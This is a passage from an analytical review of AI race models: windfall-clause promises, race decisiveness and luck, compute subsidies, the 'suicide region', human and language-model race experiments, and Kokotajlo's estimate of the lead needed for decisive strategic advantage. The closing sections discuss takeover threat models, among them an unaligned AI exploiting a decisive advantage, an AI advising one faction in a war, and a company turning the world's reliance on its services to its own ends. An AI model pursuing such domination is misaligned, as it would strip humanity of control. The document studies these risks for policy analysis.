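If the gap is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5, as before, and donation enmity is 0.2, the leader's safety is 0.4 without a promise. If the firms promise to donate half the prize, effective enmity falls to 0.28, the leader's safety rises to 0.72 and the risk of disaster drops from 60% to 28%. A promise of about 65% brings full safety. The follower has less reason to overtake because it would have to give away most of the prize if it won, and it minds losing less because the winner's donations go to causes it cares about.

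The leader benefits as well. After promising 65%, it expects a payoff of 0.87, compared with 0.4 if nobody promises anything. In this model, a firm in a dangerous race does better by giving away most of the prize, which it would otherwise probably destroy.

The promised share has to be large. In the illustrative schedule of O'Keefe and colleagues, a firm pays nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% on profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% on profits between 1% and 10%, and 50% above that. A firm earning 5 trillion dollars in 2060 would owe about 488 billion, just under a tenth of its profits. In the example, promising a tenth raises the leader's safety only from 0.40 to 0.43. Even a firm whose profits equalled world output would pay less than 47%, so this schedule cannot reach the 65% that full safety requires.

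Bova and colleagues also ask when firms would want to sign. With an enmity of 0.5 and $\mu = 2$, two firms that sign before either knows who is ahead both gain from promising the whole prize if donation enmity is at most about 0.4. This limit rises as the race gets more dangerous. Firms that already know their positions are often even more willing to sign, and the leader in the example above would do so with a donation enmity as high as 0.71.

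O'Keefe and colleagues expect the opposite. They want firms to sign early because a firm that can see a windfall coming will find the promise expensive. The disagreement is about what the leader thinks it gives up by signing. Signing only costs the leader money if it expects to win safely whatever happens, but if it thinks a close race will probably end in disaster, it gains more by signing than it gives up.

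All these results depend on the firms believing that the winner will pay. Bova and colleagues call the promise credible because firms would seldom want to leave the agreement after learning who is ahead. This shows that a firm would stay in the agreement during the race, but not that it would pay after winning. The model's payoffs assume that the winner pays. If the firms think the winner will pay with probability $p$, the model treats a promise of $\tau$ as a promise of $p\tau$. For example, if the firms promise 65% but believe there is a one-half probability of payment, safety is 0.55 instead of 1.

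There are good reasons to doubt that the winner would keep this promise. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that a firm with such profits would be among the most powerful agents in the world. It could find loopholes, outmatch any legal challenge, or bribe and threaten judges and lawmakers. They suggest giving the recipients of the money a stake in the firm, and access to any AI that would help the firm in court. These measures might work against a very rich company that still has to obey the law, but they would do little against a winner with a decisive strategic advantage, which could ignore the courts. The promise is therefore least believable when the race is closest to winner-takes-all, which is also when the firms most need it.

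The Effective Altruism Forum post *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* raises another objection, that the winner's managers would probably decide where the donations went. A chief executive who owned a tenth of the company would then go from spending a tenth of the profits to directing perhaps half of them, and a rival would hate to see that money go to the winner's political causes. In the model, the winner and loser view the donations in the same way. If instead the winner likes giving money away as much as keeping it, while the loser finds the winner's donations 80% as bad as a disaster, the same derivation shows that promising to donate half the prize lowers the leader's safety from 0.40 to 0.31. The post recommends that firms fix the recipients in advance. A commenter pointed out that the original proposal already sends the money to a trust outside the firm's control,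 which would meet much of the objection if firms set one up.

### What the model takes for granted

The formula $D/e$ follows from the rules of the race, but AI development may not follow those rules. The model assumes without argument a single finish line, one prize, and a disaster that hits every team equally.

According to Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race*, the US government treats AI as a contest with one finish line and one winner. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue that the space race ended with the Moon landing but AI competition has no such endpoint. They think the only lasting way to win a military AI race would be to conquer the rival, or to disable or threaten it so thoroughly that it could never catch up. A country with a large enough lead could do that, but it would be starting a war.

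Without a single finish line, the race becomes a series of smaller ones. If the prize were spread evenly over ten generations of AI, a team would lose roughly a tenth of the total by losing one generation, but everything in a disaster. Enmity in each round would be about 0.1, and a gap of 0.1 would be enough for full safety. This assumes the rounds are independent. If winning one round helps a team win the next, a team that loses early loses much more than a tenth. Small risks also add up from round to round, as they did for the team that kept accepting successors with only a 90% chance of being aligned.

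Participants in the LessWrong discussion disputed the idea of one prize for similar reasons. One noted that companies already profit from having the best AI at each stage, so they have reasons to stay ahead long before the race ends. The final prize is uncertain too. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, compares developers to cities rushing to bring wooden horses through their own gates without knowing whether they hold treasure or enemy soldiers. She argues that people can race hard even when the incentives don't reward speed. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly argues that the benefits of racing may be overestimated.

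In the model, the teams' beliefs about the prize determine their behaviour. If losing is really a quarter as bad as a disaster, but both teams believe that the winner takes everything, a gap of 0.2 produces an 80% risk instead of the 20% that would have been rational.

Bova and colleagues note that giving every firm a payoff of 0 after a disaster assumes that the disaster affects them all equally, as it might if governments responded by banning the technology. If a failure instead ruins only the team that caused it and leaves its rival with a payoff of 0.5, the leader's safety rises from 0.2 to 0.47 at an enmity of 1 and a gap of 0.2. This is because the follower can now gain by being cautious and letting the leader take the risk, an incentive it lacks when a disaster ruins both teams.

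*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a winner-takes-all race in which every developer suffers the catastrophe whether it wins or loses, so the cost cancels out when a developer compares racing with waiting. The cost doesn't cancel in the Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model, because the chance of disaster depends on who wins, and a team that overtakes by cutting corners makes disaster more likely. The leader in that model therefore still takes some safety precautions even at an enmity of 1. In both models only the leading team can cause a disaster, whereas in Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) one can start at any lab.

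There is a little evidence on how people behave when the risk is private. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of players chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. An unsafe move took a player 1.5 steps forward instead of 1 and paid more immediately, but it raised that player's own risk of a setback after winning or tying. The maximum risk varied by group and was 10%, 60% or 90%. Players chose unsafe development at least as often at 60% as at 90%, and their general taste for risk didn't predict their choices. They were more likely to play unsafe after their opponent had done so, and players who were behind played unsafe more than players who were ahead.

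The last finding fits the model, in which the follower always chooses less safety than the leader unless the gap is large enough for both to be safe. The evidence for it is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The researchers had planned to test the effects of risk level and risk preference, and looked at race position only after those tests found nothing. In their full analysis, the effect of position was barely significant when they accounted for each player's first move ($p = 0.048$) and not significant when they didn't ($p = 0.113$). The effect of the opponent's previous move was much more robust, and is closer to the step-by-step undercutting that leads two teams down to $D/e$.

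## Race models in which the loser keeps a share

In the Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman race, the team with the higher score wins for certain, however small its margin. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replace that rule with a probability. Two states compete to build a dangerous military technology, such as powerful AI. As before, each has a capability $x$, chooses a safety level $s$ and performs at $k = x - s$. State $i$ then wins with probability

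$$P_i = \frac{e^{m k_i}}{e^{m k_i} + e^{m k_j}}.$$

$m$ is the decisiveness of the race. At $m = 0$, each competitor is equally likely to win. As $m$ grows without limit, the model approaches the earlier one, in which the better performer always wins. The payoffs stay the same, including the $1-e$ that a loser keeps when its enmity towards the winner is $e$.

Decisiveness also connects the two payoff rules. If performance is the logarithm of power, the formula becomes

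$$P_A = \frac{a^m}{a^m + b^m}.$$

At $m=1$, A's chance of winning equals its share of power, so the relative-power model describes a group that cares only about its average payoff. At a very high $m$, the winner-takes-all model describes it instead. The last column below assumes that two rivals start with equal power and double it every six months, except that A stops for one month.

| Decisiveness | A's chance with 80 units against 20 | A's chance with 51 against 49 | A's chance after a one-month pause |
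|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 51% | 47% |
| 3 | 98% | 53% | 41% |
| 10 | nearly 100% | 60% | 24% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 98% | nearly 0% |

With the same pause, A loses three percentage points at one end of the scale and everything at the other. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low when developers still have to search through many ideas to find one that works, and high when the new technology improves on an existing one. Their example is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries were still publishing their results on fission. By 1942 the American and British governments knew roughly what they needed to build the bomb, and spending on speed rose much faster than spending on safety.

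### How luck changes the choice of safety

Suppose that each state knows the other's capability and the loser gets nothing. A state's expected payoff is then $s_iP_i$. If it cuts safety by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$, its chance of winning rises by $mP_i(1-P_i)\varepsilon$, but its AI becomes less safe by $\varepsilon$ in the cases where it wins. The two effects balance at

$$s_i = \frac{1}{m(1-P_i)},$$

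capped at 1. Two level rivals each have a 50% chance, so both choose a safety level of $2/m$. Without luck they would cut safety to zero. Solving the two states' equations together gives the following risks of disaster. The gap is the leader's advantage in capability, on a scale where full safety costs one unit.

| Decisiveness | No gap | Gap of 0.2 | Gap of 0.5 | Gap of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
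| 2 | 0% | 4% | 8% | 8% |
| 5 | 60% | 58% | 47% | 17% |
| 20 | 90% | 83% | 59% | 14% |
| No luck at all | 100% | 80% | 50% | 0% |

Luck helps most when the rivals are close, because cutting corners no longer guarantees a win, but it can make things worse when they are far apart. With a gap of 1 and no luck, the follower cannot win and the leader is perfectly safe. At the same gap and a decisiveness of 5, the follower wins about a fifth of the time, with a safety level of only 0.25.

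The gap affects whether states should know each other's capabilities. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that if capabilities are public, states may learn that they are far apart and compete less, or learn that they are close and cut safety to get ahead. In their main example, where capabilities run from 0 to 1.44 and enmity is 0.9, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge when decisiveness is above about 6 and less dangerous when it is below. Armstrong and colleagues usually found public knowledge to be worse because luck plays no part in their model.

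In a very decisive race, adding luck restores safety faster when capabilities are public than when they are private. With public capabilities, the rivals undercut each other on safety until their performances are almost equal. A little luck then makes each cut in safety much less useful, so both states quickly become more careful. With private capabilities, the winner usually finishes some way ahead, so the same amount of luck barely changes either state's chances. A weak state also can't tell whether its rival is weak too, so it keeps gambling.

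States that know nobody's capability, including their own, are still at least as safe as states that know only their own, at any level of decisiveness. Such complete ignorance is rare in practice, since a developer normally knows something about how well its own work is going.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the argument with the missile race of the 1950s. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted of factories turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds by 1959. The United States rushed to build its own. By 1961 it had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's four, and by 1965 it had over a thousand. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the United States might have held back if Moscow had proved the lead it claimed. It seems more likely that the United States would have hurried less if it had known there was no lead,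 since it sped up after Sputnik, when Moscow did prove one. Secrecy made the race worse on either reading, but a single episode that can be read in several ways isn't a test of the model.

They also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. Let $\gamma$ be the weight of the winner's safety in the overall result and $1-\gamma$ the weight of the loser's. When nobody knows any capability, safety is lower than before by a factor of

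$$\gamma + (1-\gamma)(1-e),$$

unless the cap of 1 applies. If both count equally and the loser gets nothing, safety halves. At an enmity of 0.5 it falls by a quarter. Each state bears the full cost of its own precautions, in the form of a lower chance of winning, but supplies only part of the safety. This matters more in a slow takeoff, in which the runner-up also has a very powerful system.

### Performance bought with computing power

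In Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, developers buy their capability instead of being born with it. Each buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. Its chance of winning is its share of total performance,

$$q_i = \frac{p_i}{\sum_j p_j}, \qquad p_i = B X_{p,i}^{\beta},$$

where $X_{p,i}$ is the computing power spent on performance and $\beta$ measures how well performance scales with it. The losers get nothing, but for a developer that cares only about averages this is the same as dividing the prize by performance. It is not the same as dividing it by computing power. If $\beta = 0.5$, a developer that spends ten times as much computing power on performance as its only rival has a 76% chance of winning, compared with the 91% share that a tenfold advantage represents when power is measured in chips.

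Safety in this model is the odds that a developer avoids a disaster:

$$s_i = A X_{s,i}^{\alpha} p_i^{-\theta}.$$

Here $X_{s,i}$ is the computing power used for safety, $\alpha$ measures how well safety scales with it, and $\theta$ measures how much harder it is to make a stronger system safe. Jensen and colleagues find that when developers are identical, more expensive computing power makes disaster less likely if and only if $\theta > \alpha/\beta$.

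Suppose that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 0.5 and cheaper chips lead everyone to double both kinds of spending. This multiplies the odds of safety by $2^{\alpha - \theta\beta}$. If $\theta$ is 2, odds of 4 to 1 fall to 2.8 to 1, and the chance of avoiding a disaster drops from 80% to 74%. If $\theta$ is 0.5, the odds rise to 4.8 to 1 and the chance rises to 83%. Whether cheaper chips are dangerous therefore depends on how quickly safety gets harder as AI improves, which nobody has measured for the relevant systems.

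A large enough subsidy for one developer can make a disaster as unlikely as the subsidiser wants, because a developer with a huge advantage can be careful and still win. Small subsidies are less reliable. Giving cheap chips to a slightly more careful developer often lowers safety, while giving them to a much more careful one typically raises it. When safety and performance conflict strongly, it is better to help the more productive developer than to help the others catch up. So developers still neglect safety most in a close race, even though this model divides the prize smoothly.

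A race can be dangerous even when being ahead brings little advantage. In the calibrated model by Gan, three labs compete for a commercial prize worth half of everything they have at stake. At the fitted sensitivity to arrival time, being a month ahead of both rivals raises a lab's share of the prize only from 33% to 35%. The labs still race through takeoff in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe, while under a common rule on research they would take 69 months with a chance of about 4%. Even a small gain is worth pursuing for each lab because it bears only a third of the danger that its own speed adds.

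Gan chose the sensitivity to make the labs race at the assumed speed, so the result shows how weak a contest can be and still produce such a race, but not whether real labs face such a contest. In the same model, labs that publish all their capability findings at once slow down to the common pace. Unlike the public information discussed above, which covers only test scores, these findings include a lab's methods, so publishing them gives away its lead.

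### A share of the market each round and a prize at the end

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) combines the two payoff rules in one race. Developers need $W$ rounds of safe work to reach AI supremacy in some field. Unsafe development is $s$ times as fast and avoids a cost $c$ that safe developers pay each round. In every round the developers divide a market benefit $b$ in proportion to their speed. Whoever finishes first gets a prize $B$, and developers who tie split it.

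With $b=4$, $c=1$ and $s=1.5$, a developer's payoff per round is as follows.

| | Rival develops safely | Rival develops unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | $b/2 - c = 1$ | $b/(s+1) - c = 0.6$ |
| Unsafe | $sb/(s+1) = 2.4$ | $b/2 = 2$ |

A developer earns more in any single round by working unsafely, whatever its rival does. Two risks can offset this advantage. In each round, unsafe work has probability $p_{fo}$ of being discovered, in which case its developer earns nothing that round and a safe rival takes the whole market. An unsafe developer may also suffer a setback that destroys everything it has earned, with probability $p_r$ if it is always unsafe and proportionally less if it is sometimes safe.

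A safe developer facing an unsafe rival has 40% of the market in every round. In the terms used here, this is a one-off reduction, because nobody reinvests the income in faster growth. The safe developer also falls another half-step behind each round, but that matters only because of the prize at the end.

The effect of the prize depends on how far away it is. When the finish line is near, $B/W$ is much larger than $b$ and the market hardly matters. Two safe developers then do better than two unsafe ones if

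$$p_r > 1 - \frac{1}{s}.$$

Han and colleagues assume that developers tend to copy whoever is doing better. Safe development spreads if it earns more on average against a mixture of half safe and half unsafe rivals. A safe developer gets half the prize from a safe rival and nothing from an unsafe one, while an unsafe developer gets the whole prize from a safe rival and half from an unsafe one, sooner but with a risk of losing it. The condition works out as

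$$p_r > 1 - \frac{1}{3s}.$$

When the end of the race is far away, only market payoffs matter. The table below compares the two cases for $s=1.5$, using the round payoffs above and a 50% chance that unsafe work is discovered.

| | Near finish line | Far finish line |
|---|---|---|
| Developers earn more if all are safe than if all are unsafe | setback risk above 33% | setback risk above 33% |
| Safe development spreads | setback risk above 78% | at any setback risk |

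If the setback risk is 60%, developers with a near finish line all become unsafe, although they would be better off if they were all safe. With a far finish line they become safe, even though the technology and the market are the same and only the weight of the final prize differs. More developers make the near finish line worse, because at least one of them is more likely to be unsafe and win.

When the finish line is far and the risk of a setback is below 33%, Han and colleagues recommend the opposite policy, encouraging risk, because developers would earn more by taking risks than by being safe. However, they measure social welfare by the developers' average payoff. They check that the result holds when a setback also hurts the other developers, but they don't count the effects on people outside the race. If a technology's failure could harm the public, a 30% chance of a setback doesn't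 justify encouraging risk.

### What the follower's share does to the leader

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* lets the loser's share vary directly. Two players can deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is worth $V$ if it is aligned. Deployment costs $I$, and $\pi$ is the probability that the AGI is aligned. If it isn't, both players lose $D$. The leader is whoever deploys first, and the follower keeps a share $S$ of the value:

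$$L = (1-S)\pi V - (1-\pi)D - I, \qquad F = S\pi V - (1-\pi)D.$$

A player races when leading beats following. The catastrophe term cancels, so racing begins when $V$ reaches

$$V_P = \frac{I}{(1-2S)\pi}.$$

But leading is worth more than nothing only when $V$ reaches

$$V_S = \frac{I + (1-\pi)D}{(1-S)\pi}.$$

The paper calls the range between these two values the suicide region. In this region, a player deploys an AGI that it expects to make it worse off, because it expects to do even worse as the follower. Suppose that deploying subtracts 1 from a player's payoff, a catastrophe subtracts 10 from each player's payoff, and alignment succeeds half the time.

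| Follower's share | Value at which racing begins | Value at which leading is worth more than nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 12 |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 13 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 16 |
| 0.4 | 10 | 20 |
| 0.45 | 20 | 22 |

For example, if an AGI is worth 10 and the follower keeps nothing, the leader expects to lose 1 and the follower expects to lose 5, so both rush to deploy. If the follower keeps 40%, each expects to lose 3 whoever goes first, so neither has a reason to rush. Each unit of expected payoff that moves from the leader to the follower reduces the incentive to be first by two units, because the leader loses one and the follower gains one.

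A small share doesn't help much, as the second row shows. The share that closes the region is

$$S^* = \frac{(1-\pi)D}{I + 2(1-\pi)D},$$

which is about 45.5% in this example and approaches one half as the catastrophe gets worse. If $D$ were 100 instead of 10, the follower would need 49.5%. The paper recommends combining such sharing with a penalty for deploying without a safety certificate, but in its basic case it expects $S$ to be about zero, because it assumes that the first AGI gives its owner domination in every domain. That assumption does most of the work. A follower that kept a quarter of the value would halve the incentive to be first, apart from the cost of deployment.

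The cancellation also holds only if the follower faces exactly the same chance of catastrophe as the leader. If the follower's AGI would be aligned with probability $\pi'$, a term $(\pi - \pi')D$ remains in the comparison. The paper uses this term to explain why developers hurry when they think they are more careful than their rivals, and why they hurry more when the catastrophe would be worse. Conversely, a developer that expects its rival to take another year and use it for safety research has a reason to wait, and that reason gets stronger as $D$ rises.

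Roussel and colleagues model a pause that does lower the risk, and the size of the catastrophe matters again. In their game the loser keeps $1-W$, where $W$ is the winner's advantage, and racing brings a 15% risk that the winner's AI gets out of control. Suppose that two states are level. At the lower of the two levels of uncertainty they consider, racing against a state that pauses raises the racer's chance of winning from 50% to 82%. The cost of losing control, $C$, is in multiples of the value of winning safely. From their formulas, each state prefers to pause

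- if the other also pauses, when $C \ge 2.6W - 1$;
- even if the other races, when $C \ge 9.9W - 1$.

If the winner takes everything, a mutual pause holds when losing control is at least 1.6 times as bad as winning is good, and a state pauses alone only when it is at least 8.9 times as bad. If the loser keeps 30%, these thresholds fall to 0.8 and 5.9. Once the loser keeps about 62%, a mutual pause holds even if losing control is no worse than getting nothing. The loser's share therefore has a large effect on whether two states can agree to stop, and in absolute terms it changes the threshold for stopping alone even more.

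*Strategic Preemption* predicts that reliable monitoring would calm the early race, because a leader could see that its rival was far from finishing. Near the end, monitoring could set off a sprint when the follower saw that it was about to lose everything. Emery-Xu and colleagues found the same two effects, which *Strategic Preemption* places at different stages of the race. The paper therefore recommends agreeing to share the prize as well as monitoring.

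### People and language models in the same race

Fernández Domingos and Han based the human experiment described earlier on the repeated race, and Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play the same game in *Humans Are More Diverse*. Each round, players earn the amounts in the table for Han and colleagues' model. The race lasts at least five rounds and has a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, so it lasts nine on average. The player who is further ahead at the end gets 100 points, or each gets 50 in a tie. Only winners and tied players risk a setback, which wipes out all their points. The loser keeps what it earned during the race, usually about 5 to 20 points.

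The prize gives each player a strong incentive to be slightly less safe than a safe rival. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds and the maximum risk is 90%. Two players who are always safe get 59 points each. If one of them makes a single unsafe move, it wins outright with a 10% risk of a setback and expects 99 points. But if both are always unsafe, each expects about 7. As in the one-shot race, each player has an incentive to undercut the other's safety, and both end up much worse off if neither is safe.

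Pham and colleagues had each of seven models play 30 races against a copy of itself, and compared the models with 340 of the human players. The table shows the share of unsafe choices in the first five rounds.

| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% |

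Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the seventh model, fell between the other two Gemini models. The players also differed in ways the averages don't show. Pham and colleagues sorted the races into eleven common patterns of play. People's races appeared in all eleven, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's fell into three mostly safe patterns. Claude Opus 5 made the unsafe choice in nearly every decision when the maximum risk was 10% and in almost none when it was 90%.

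In a statistical model of people's choices, the opponent's last move accounted for 48% of the predictive weight. For Claude Sonnet 5 the figure was 51%, but GPT-5-nano's choices depended more on how far ahead or behind it was.

The prompt included a sentence telling the model how much risk its executive liked. Changing that sentence from the most cautious description to the boldest raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. In contrast, people's own taste for risk didn't predict how they played.

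It is also unclear whether the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this only on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that is not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. The stronger models may do much better, but the study does not show that they do. Four of the seven are small, cheap versions, although the study's title uses the word "frontier".

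The human results are a better test of the theory, and they don't fit it closely. One evolutionary model of this game resembles Han and colleagues' model but adds a strategy that plays unsafe first and then copies its opponent. In that model, 98% of choices are unsafe when the maximum risk is 60%, but only 2% are when it is 90%. People played much the same way at both risk levels. Fernández Domingos and Han got closer to the human data only by making the imitation of successful strategies so weak that behaviour became mostly random.

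Both experiments provide little evidence about what a real AI company would do. The players were individual people or language models answering single prompts, they decided within minutes and couldn't talk to each other, and a setback hurt only the player who took the risk. A language model's choices in the game also aren't evidence of how its maker behaves. The experiments do show that people often choose speed even when the risk to themselves is high.

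Both experiments also kept the prize the same, so they cannot show whether a larger share for the loser would make players act more safely. Earlier tournament experiments that Fernández Domingos and Han review suggest it would, since people often took more risk when a contest was closer to winner-takes-all. Giving the loser 0, 25 or 50 of the 100 points would test this directly in the AI race.

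## Whether a lead of months or years is enough for domination

All of these race models fix the winner's prize in advance, but leave open how large a lead a developer needs to take everything. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) estimated that in a gradual takeoff, a developer would need a lead of between about four months and three years. Kokotajlo later found a serious mistake in the argument, though not in that estimate.

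Kokotajlo's argument was aimed at people who expect AI to spread as industry did, with steady growth across many projects that trade with and steal from one another. They expect that no project will get far ahead, and that coalitions will form against any that does. Christiano had recently described the future as "like the Industrial Revolution but 10x-100x faster". Kokotajlo accepted this description but still put the chance that a single project or AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage at 30% or more. His main worry was that an unaligned AI in the leading project would use the advantage. A project with an aligned AI might not use it, and might instead help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised projects.

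### Thirty years of industrial progress

Under the Elo formula, a chess player rated 400 points above another wins about 90% of the time. Emery-Xu and colleagues use the same formula for races, with performance in place of ratings. Kokotajlo applied it to war, guessing that Germany in 1939 would have rated about 400 points above the entire world of 1910. He also guessed that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest state could have conquered the whole world as it was thirty years earlier.

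Most of the evidence is military. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and a fighter plane could keep shooting down planes thirty years older until it ran out of ammunition. In 1910, any great power could have conquered Africa, Asia and South America if the others had let it. On this evidence, nobody conquered the world in the industrial era because nobody got thirty years ahead of the other leading states. That is compatible with the examples of electricity and cars in Astral Codex Ten, where the pioneers' lead was too short to change the balance of power.

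If progress is $s$ times as fast as in the industrial era, a lead of $30/s$ years should give the same advantage as a 30-year lead did then. At ten times the speed this is three years, and at a hundred times it is 0.3 years, or a little under four months.

One commenter doubted that Germany's army would have got far in 1910, because the world couldn't yet have supplied enough fuel and steel. Kokotajlo thought the army would conquer western Europe first and use the resources it found there. The commenter also pointed to the American invasion of Afghanistan, where the United States suffered a political defeat even though most of its opponents' serious weapons dated from the Soviet war of the 1980s. These cases suggest that a thirty-year lead is enough to win battles, but not necessarily to dominate the world.

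Another commenter objected that the figure comes from countries that were already a large part of the world. An AI project spending a billion dollars a year is about 1/100,000 of the world economy and would have to double about seventeen times to match it. Kokotajlo answered that Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with less than 1/100,000 of the region's income and ruled it three years later. Participants in Grace's reading group had argued over the same conquest, since the Spanish had help from epidemics and local rebels. Kokotajlo replied there that an AI would have allies too, and that its takeover might look like a world war between human factions, with the AI advising one of them. This is a fair point about how a small force can win, but it gives no way to work out how many years of lead a project of a given size needs, so the thirty-year figure remains an estimate for great powers.

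### Whether a project can keep its secrets

A project also has to gain such a lead and keep it. The usual objection is that this requires innovating faster than the rest of the world combined. Kokotajlo replied with a simple model in which each project can use its own private innovations and everything that is public. In this model, the project with the most private innovations is ahead of every rival, even though the rest of the world discovers far more in total. If projects with more innovations also innovate faster, the gap widens.

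Secrets can escape through leaks, spying or sales. Kokotajlo argued that leaks and spying depend on people and institutions, so they would not become 10 to 100 times as fast along with AI research. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project but still needed four more years to build a bomb. Britain tried to keep its early industrial technology at home by law, but smugglers got the blueprints and expertise out. Kokotajlo thought a whole economy was much leakier than one AI project.

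Some of his later evidence points the other way. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he said that security experts at major AI labs tell him the Chinese Communist Party has probably already penetrated the labs. One commenter on the 2019 argument suggested that stolen code may still be of limited use if the thief has only a few months to learn to work with it. But a participant in Grace's group asked why a government with good surveillance couldn't run the leader's code as soon as the leader did.

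Kokotajlo noted that DeepMind, Google's AI company, was losing roughly a billion dollars a year without having to sell its secrets. He thought investors, a parent company or a government could fund a leading project for about five years. In his illustration, the leading companies "go quiet" and the front-runner's lead narrows from a year to six months. He equated those six months with 15 to 150 years of industrial progress, which requires AI progress to be 30 to 300 times as fast as industrial progress. But he started from speeds of 10 to 100 times, at which six months is worth only 5 to 50 years. A six-month lead is worth thirty years only if progress is sixty times as fast.

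Christiano objected in the comments that projects also pay to use each other's private innovations. A project that sells nothing has less money for this, and for the computing power, energy and data that he thought drive most AI progress. He argued that a moonshot can do without trade while its products are worth little, but that once AI is very valuable, the projects that trade will be radically faster, which makes hoarding an ongoing reduction in the terms used here.

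Kokotajlo replied that this matters only in the long run, since investors can cover a few lean years. Wei Dai, another commenter, doubted that they could. If AI were making the economy grow that fast, the world might put a tenth of its output into AI research, and even Google couldn't match that without earning profits. If the economy doubles every year, a backer whose wealth stays fixed has an eighth of its former share after three years. Kokotajlo accepted that this was a problem and suggested that a government could avoid it by taxing the growing AI industry to pay for a secret project.

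Christiano found domination by a state more plausible than domination by a company. He said that a major world power could pull ahead in technology and win a war handily, and that this would take less and less time as progress sped up. But a project with more computing power than all its rivals combined would already need a large share of the world's spending, he argued, which would make it closer to a coalition of states than to a company.

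Wei Dai also suggested in *Six AI Risk/Strategy Ideas* that an AI company could earn money without revealing its methods, as a search engine does by selling answers and keeping its algorithms secret. The company could fund itself this way until it was far enough ahead to win an open war, or until so much of the world's thinking ran on its services that it could turn all of it to its own ends at once. Several companies might be in the second position at the same time, if many services depended on each of them. Winner-takes-all models fit this case poorly, because it has several potential winners and being ahead doesn't determine which of them acts.

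### A lead in ideas and a lead in time

Kokotajlo withdrew the argument in January 2021, in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage). Many commenters had doubted that a leader could keep its lead, but he thought they had all missed the actual mistake. He had treated the number of ideas a project was ahead by as if it were a number of years.

Suppose every project gains about 100 ideas a year and the leader is 300 ideas ahead, so its nearest rival is three years behind. If progress then speeds up tenfold for everyone, the leader is still 300 ideas ahead, but the rival can cover that distance in 3.6 months. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need a lead of 3,000 ideas, which would have been a thirty-year lead at the old speed. This is why Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead throughout a gradual takeoff is almost as hard as growing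 a three-year lead into a thirty-year one during the twentieth century.

The conclusion depends on where the extra speed comes from. Kokotajlo compared two projects that hoard everything to two identical cars accelerating up a ramp onto a motorway. The distance between them grows, but a car that entered the ramp three seconds ahead is still three seconds ahead at the top. If the leading project instead takes 90% of its new ideas from public work and discovers only 10% itself, the public work acts like a strong wind that pushes both cars equally and supplies 90% of their acceleration. The leader's advantage then grows slightly in distance but shrinks dramatically in time.

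A short calculation shows by how much. Let $w$ be the fraction of each project's progress that comes from public discoveries, and suppose that the rest is proportional to the ideas the project already has. If the leader starts $L$ ideas and $T$ years ahead, then by the time progress is $s$ times as fast its lead is roughly

$$L\,s^{1-w} \text{ ideas}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad T\,s^{-w} \text{ years}.$$

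For a leader that starts 300 ideas and three years ahead, this gives the following.

| Progress from public discoveries | Lead when progress is 10 times as fast | Lead when progress is 100 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,000 ideas, or 3 years | 30,000 ideas, or 3 years |
| 50% | 950 ideas, or 11 months | 3,000 ideas, or 3.6 months |
| 70% | 600 ideas, or 7 months | 1,200 ideas, or 6 weeks |
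| 90% | 380 ideas, or 4.5 months | 475 ideas, or 2.5 weeks |
| All | 300 ideas, or 3.6 months | 300 ideas, or 11 days |

If thirty years of industrial progress is enough for conquest, a project needs a lead of 3,000 ideas, however fast it works. A project that relies entirely on its own work reaches that lead with a tenfold speed-up, and one that does half its own work reaches it with a hundredfold speed-up. If 90% of ideas come from outside the project, which is Kokotajlo's figure, the leader has about an eighth of the lead it needs at a tenfold speed-up and a sixth at a hundredfold one. Every leak or sale that gives away its methods shrinks its lead further.

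The shrinking lead also matters to a front-runner that plans to use it for safety work, such as Bostrom's six-month control method. A developer with a three-year lead could leave that work until the end and then find that its lead had shrunk to 4.5 months. But if AI has also made safety research ten times as fast, the work would take less than three weeks. A cautious leader would therefore run short of time only to the extent that its safety work relies on things that don't speed up, such as human judgement or long trials.

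### What Kokotajlo kept

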